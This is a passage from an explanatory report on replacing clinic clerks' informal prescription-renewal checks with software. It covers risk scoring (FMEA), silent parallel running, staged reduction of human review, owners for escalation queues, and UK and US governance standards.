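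### Surveillance and the loss of discretion

A written record of informal checks can also be used against the people who make them. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026), an essay on decision-support software, describes organisations that track how often clinicians override an AI's advice. If disagreeing means extra paperwork or scrutiny, clinicians may follow the advice to protect themselves. The renewal desk's log could have a similar effect if a manager used it to rank the clerks. Clerks might stop raising doubts that usually come to nothing, or invent some to look diligent. Leaving names off the log would help, though with only three clerks a manager could probably guess who wrote what.

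Turning a judgement into a rule can also make it worse. Furniss and colleagues saw problems even with writing down an order of priority for the unit's drugs, because a less important drug may sensibly go first if it takes only a few minutes. They suggest that staff share and discuss their strategies so that others can learn them. The clinic could likewise record that somebody must look into requests that seem odd, and give examples, without trying to list every kind.

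Some discretion should still be recorded, because some receptionists' judgements are unfair to patients and a manager can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed. The clerks might also welcome official recognition of work they already do. But the clinic should decide who will see the map, and what they may use it for, before asking the clerks to help draw it.

### Whether mapping improves care

There is little evidence that mapping improves patients' outcomes. Antonacci and colleagues did not analyse the results of the 105 projects they reviewed, so their review does not show whether patients did better. Project teams reported a more realistic understanding of current practice, because they had heard from the people doing the work. That benefit is plausible, but the teams were describing their own projects, and teams whose maps proved useless may not have published.

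Many maps may also have led to no changes. Only 42% of the studies reported that anyone had acted on the map, and none met all ten of the reviewers' criteria for good mapping. Boegli and colleagues found a lower rate in poorer countries, where seven of 26 studies reported changes and six had asked local staff to check the final map. Some teams may have made changes without reporting them.

These reviews are also only loosely relevant to automation. About 10% of the studies in the larger review involved health information technology, and most of the others aimed to improve an existing process. People mapping a clinic to shorten its queues might even count the clerk's conversation with the nurse as a delay and remove it.

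Researchers could test directly whether mapping helps by taking a group of clinics about to install the same renewal software and randomly choosing half to map the work done at their desks first. Once the software was running, they could send every clinic the same simulated requests, including an early one for an inhaler and one for a drug that a hospital had just stopped, and count how many reached someone who questioned them.

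## From the map to deployment: risk scoring, parallel running and named owners

A map of the renewal desk protects patients only if the clinic uses it to decide what will happen to each informal check once the software arrives. The clinic can keep a check, build it into the software, give it to a named person, or drop it and record the reason. For the six checks its team found, the decisions might be:

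| Informal check | Decision | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the date with the last prescription | Build in | The software holds early requests for the duty nurse |
| Looking through unscanned hospital letters | Keep | A clerk reads them before the software approves anything that day |
| Querying a pharmacy's request for every drug on a list | Build in | The software holds the request until a clerk has phoned the pharmacy |
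| Choosing a doctor who knows the patient | Drop | The next available doctor takes it, because the log showed delays and few changes |
| Noticing a confused caller | Keep | Whoever answers the phone still tells the nurse |
| Hearing that a patient isn't answering the door | Give to a named person | The driver phones the duty nurse directly |

Keeping a check can reduce the speed the clinic is paying for. The software could approve a request at 2 a.m. on Sunday, before a clerk opens Monday's letters. To keep the check, the clinic would have to hold weekend requests until Monday, or at least those from patients who had recently been in hospital.

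Adding a check can also shift work between staff. Haque and colleagues advise organisations to anticipate changes in people's roles before they automate. At this clinic, the clerks used to settle the easy early requests, such as those from patients going on holiday, and pass on only the worrying ones. The nurse may now get all the early requests.

Requiring managers to write down why they are dropping a check makes them state what they think it was for. That might have helped at UCSF before the hospital stopped having a pharmacist look at the robot's packages.

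### Scoring how each step can fail

A team with limited time can use *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) to decide which checks matter most. The team goes through the map step by step and lists how each step could fail, why, and what would happen to the patient. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A detection score of 1 means someone would almost certainly catch the failure in time, and 10 means almost nobody would. The team multiplies the three scores, works on the failures with the highest results, and scores them again after making changes. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Literature review and environmental scan on approaches to review and investigation* (2017) judged the method suitable for health software.

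Suppose the failure is that the clinic renews a drug that a hospital has just stopped. The team gives it 8 for severity and 3 for frequency. While a clerk still reads the unscanned letters, detection scores 2:

8 × 3 × 2 = 48

If the software takes over and nobody reads the letters, the failure is as severe and as frequent as before, but much harder to detect:

8 × 3 × 9 = 216

A team that doesn't know about the clerk's check can go wrong in two ways. It may look only at the official steps, see nothing that would catch the error, and score detection as 9 both before and after automation. Or it may remember that such errors almost never reach patients, credit the doctor's signature for catching them, and score detection as 2 both times. Either way, the total stays the same and the software appears not to affect the risk.

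### What the multiplied score means

Critics of FMEA object that the scores are ranks, so multiplying them has no firm meaning. A failure with a frequency score of 6 is not necessarily twice as common as one with a score of 3. If the team's scale defines 3 as once in 2,000 requests and 6 as once in 100, a failure scored 6 happens 20 times as often as one scored 3. Very different problems can also have the same product. A severe failure that staff nearly always catch (8 × 3 × 2) and a trivial one that they usually miss (2 × 3 × 8) both come to 48.

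Teams can also disagree about the scores, and multiplying them magnifies small differences. Lowering each of the stopped drug's scores of 8, 3 and 9 by one point gives a product of 112, while raising each by one point gives 360.

Real counts are better than FMEA scores where the clinic can get them. The clinic handles about 20,000 requests a year. If one in 500 is for a drug that a hospital has just stopped, and clerks catch 36 of those 40, four get through. Without the clerks, all 40 would get through. That is a tenfold increase, but the FMEA score rose only 4.5-fold. The clinic could get the 36 from the clerks' log, but to find the other four it would have to compare old hospital letters with the prescriptions that followed.

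Defenders can reply that the total is only meant to rank problems for discussion, and that a rough ranking is better than none when nobody has counts. This is reasonable if the same people score the same step before and after a change. In the example, the rise in the detection score from 2 to 9 shows the whole problem without any multiplication. A sensible team would review every step whose detection score rises and every failure that could kill someone, whatever the totals.

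If a clerk scores detection as 2 and the manager scores it as 7, the clerk may be counting a check the manager has never heard of. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement, so the team should ask each of them who would catch the error, and how.

### Running the software alongside the staff

*Parallel running* means operating the automated system alongside the old process, without acting on its output, to compare the two. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems, companies and patient advocates, calls this silent evaluation. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for health centres in New York, places silent evaluation before a small pilot and then wider deployment. The slides do not specify how long each stage should last or what to compare.

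How often the software and the staff agree can be a very misleading measure of how well the software works. Suppose the clinic runs the software silently for four weeks, and in that time staff approve 1,552 of 1,600 requests without a query and question the other 48. Software that approved every request would agree with the staff 97% of the time and miss all 48 requests they questioned.

The team should therefore start with the 48 requests that staff questioned or changed. For each one, it should check whether the software would have held it and, if not, what information the clerk had that the software lacked. This might be a letter in a tray or the sound of a caller's voice. The team should also look at requests that the software would have held but staff approved. Some will be errors that the clerks missed, and the rest will be false alarms that somebody has to clear after the launch.

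Four weeks may not be long enough. If only 12 of the 48 queries uncovered a real problem, software that misses one in five such problems would still have a 7% chance of catching all 12.

The comparison works only if staff decide without seeing the software's answer, as the pharmacists did in the study of kidney-related doses.

Silent running cannot show what happens when people start to rely on the software. The clerks are still at the desk, so the driver still has someone to tell about an unanswered door. The software does not send its escalations to anyone, so nobody learns whether they would arrive.

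### Removing human review in stages

Once the software's decisions take effect, the clinic can reduce human review gradually, as Utah plans to do with its automated renewals. Each stage can detect different problems:

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Requests that staff question and the software would approve | Escalations that reach nobody; changes in how people behave |
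| A person approves each renewal first | Mistakes visible in the record; escalations that go astray | Facts missing from the record; careless approvals |
| A person reviews every renewal afterwards | The same mistakes, plus patients who soon return with a problem | Harm that happens before the review |
| A person reviews a sample | Common mistakes | Most rare mistakes |

The clinic should decide when to move to the next stage by counting difficult cases, because a fixed number of weeks or patients may include very few. If one renewal in 500 involves a recently stopped drug, a stage that covers 250 renewals has only a 39% chance of including at least one. The software could complete that stage without an error and never have been tested on a recently stopped drug.

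Sampling finds rare mistakes slowly. If the software wrongly renewed 40 prescriptions a year and the clinic reviewed a random 5% of renewals, the sample would include no wrong renewals in about five months out of six, and would have a 13% chance of including none all year. The clinic can improve these odds by also reviewing every renewal of the kinds in which clerks used to find problems, such as those for patients just out of hospital. It still needs the random sample to find problems that the clerks never noticed.

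### Why reviewers may stop noticing

The middle stages depend on reviewers paying attention, which is hard when the software is nearly always right. AHRQ compares clinicians who supervise AI with pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots turned flying into monitoring. New kinds of error followed, including missed warnings, too much trust in the system and loss of manual skill. Aviation reduced these problems through research, redesign and training, but a clinic with three clerks has much less money for training than an airline.

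The comparison with aviation does not show how quickly a clinician's attention fades. Among the healthcare cases, the closest evidence comes from RadPlan, where within months staff were making fewer alternative radiotherapy plans.

An agreement rate cannot show that reviewers are paying less attention, and may even make this look like progress. If reviewers change 3% of the software's decisions in the first month and 1% in the sixth, agreement rises from 97% to 99%, whether the software has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking.

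The clinic could tell these apart by adding a few fictitious requests with known problems each month and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 20 at first and 12 of 20 six months later, the review is getting weaker. The clinic would need a reliable way to stop the fictitious prescriptions before they reached a pharmacy. It could also ask reviewers to decide some real cases before they see the software's answer, which would keep them in practice and show what they decide without it.

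CHAI's slides include a tool that rates an AI product's risk on 11 factors affecting patient safety. For the human review factor, a product is low risk if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it, medium if review is optional, and high if no provider reviews it. This is a sensible starting point, but the rating doesn't account for how careful the review is. A pharmacist reviewed the order for 38½ tablets, and the robot still packed them.

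### Named owners for queues and escalations

Human review and the software's own rules both produce cases that somebody has to handle. Every exception queue and escalation needs a named recipient, a time limit, an acknowledgement, and a count of the cases that enter and leave.

"The duty nurse" is a named recipient only if the rota names one person and a backup for every hour the software runs. A shared inbox has no owner, because everyone with access may assume that a colleague will check it.

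The time limit should be short enough for the most urgent case that could be in the queue. Most early inhaler requests are harmless, but one may come from a patient who is struggling to breathe, so a limit of three working days would be too long. When the limit passes, the case should go automatically to the backup, and then to a doctor.

An acknowledgement means the recipient has accepted the case. A delivery notice is not enough, since a message can sit unopened, as many of the pharmacists' messages at Birmingham may have done. Until someone accepts the case, the sender should remain responsible. If the software sent it, a named person at the clinic has to be responsible.

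Counting is simple arithmetic:

cases open at the end = cases open at the start + cases entering − cases leaving

If 12 cases are open on Monday morning, 30 more arrive and staff close 27, 15 should be open that evening. If the list shows 11, four have disappeared. The clinic should also compare the number of cases the software sent with the number the nurse received. Comparing signed orders with orders received each day would probably have exposed Spokane's unwatched queue within days of the launch.

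The clinic can also use the counts to check whether the owner has enough time. If 30 cases arrive each day and each takes six minutes, the nurse needs three hours a day. A nurse with two hours can clear 20, so the backlog grows by 10 a day and reaches 50 by the end of a five-day week. The clinic should subtract those three hours from the time the software saves the clerks.

Patients can help notice lost cases if the clinic tells them what to expect, such as a nurse's call by noon tomorrow, and which number to ring if the call doesn't come. This also makes the patient's part in the process explicit.

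Official advice covers some of this. In its slides, CHAI advises organisations to define escalation and override paths, and its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* lists "process and workflow owners" among their needs. But the owner of a process may not know that a particular patient's request has been waiting for days.

### England's clinical safety standards

England's clinical safety standards for health software are DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior registered clinician, and a *hazard log*. The log lists the ways a product could harm patients, the controls against each one and the remaining risk. A *safety case* sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe to release.

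A general practice must make its own assessment even when the manufacturer has already made one. This assessment is a natural place to record informal checks, because a manufacturer cannot know what the receptionists at one practice notice. NHS England recognises that a practice may lack the expertise and suggests asking its commissioning organisation or local network for help, but people there may know little about the practice's front desk. The guide describes workshops for finding hazards and names several methods, including the structured what-if technique. If clerks attend, participants could ask what would happen if the clerks were no longer there.

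The standards' guidance comes closest to addressing lost checks in its definition of "existing controls". Safehand, a firm that trains people to use the standards, quotes the definition in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) as covering measures that are "currently in place and will remain in place post implementation". Read literally, this means that a clinic may not count the clerk's look at the letters if the software will end it, so the team would correctly rate the risk without that check. But the definition does not prompt anyone to list the controls that the software will remove, so a team that had never heard of the clerk's check could miss its loss.

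Safehand finds that organisations interpret the term very differently. It counts measures present in the clinical setting, including common practices and professional training, in light of the product's intended use. A team that does the same could wrongly count a habit that the product will end, unless it thinks carefully about how the work will change. A separate column in the hazard log for controls that the product removes would avoid the confusion.

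The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England describes compliance as mandatory in its guide, but according to the supporting information for its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, which is a weaker duty. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow standards that organisations must comply with, and extend the duty to IT providers. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

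NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, which found that the standards did not adequately cover AI or interactions between complex systems, and that monitoring after launch needed strengthening. It then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and said it would publish a report on the responses. None of the 41 consultation questions is about informal work. One is about whether the standards should cover organisations' accountability for risks that can transfer across systems, which could include some hidden handoffs. In another, respondents can propose missing requirements.

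### Voluntary guidance in the United States

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* is voluntary guidance for American hospitals, published in 2025 by CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Under the guidance, organisations should name who is responsible for monitoring each tool's performance, and discuss that responsibility with outside suppliers when they negotiate the contract.

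The guidance warns that AI may require large changes to clinical workflows, which could disrupt established processes and cause errors. But it does not mention informal checks or advise organisations to map the existing work. It also suggests only periodic monitoring for administrative or documentation tools, and more frequent monitoring for tools that inform clinical decisions. A hospital could easily class renewal requests or appointment booking as administrative, though staff do much of their unrecorded checking during these tasks. However, the guidance first tells hospitals to consider how close a tool is to patient care and what could go wrong, so a hospital that had mapped the work might choose closer monitoring.

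CHAI (2026) followed this on 27 May with governance playbooks in eight areas, including risk assessment, training and supplier management. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in early June, according to Healthcare Dive. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certification covers an organisation's governance and monitoring, not individual AI products. A certified hospital could therefore still install a tool that removes a check nobody has recorded.

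According to CHAI's slides, 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI tools, but fewer than 30% have a formal framework for governing them. In the same slides, CHAI advises organisations to plan deployment with the people who will use the tool. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) includes workflow integration in its advice on managing the risks of clinical AI. Either piece of advice could lead a hospital to ask staff what they notice, although neither specifically calls for a search for informal checks.

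### Reporting errors that involve AI

Some lost checks will come to light only after deployment. In August 2026, the US patient safety organisation ECRI extended its reporting network to problems with AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network has collected confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. It also accepts reports of errors that someone caught before they reached a patient, so a successful informal check can now leave a record outside the hospital.

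ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is too small to establish how common such errors are, but more than a third of respondents did not know whether they had seen one, even though their jobs mostly involve safety.

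Joint Commission and CHAI similarly recommend confidential reporting to an independent body, and AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event and add AI categories to their incident forms. The definition matters because automation can remove a check without producing a wrong output. If software renews an inhaler prescription early, as its rules allow, staff may see no AI error to report. Incident forms could also include a question about who would have caught the problem before the clinic introduced the software, to help identify checks that the map missed, such as one a clerk used to make.
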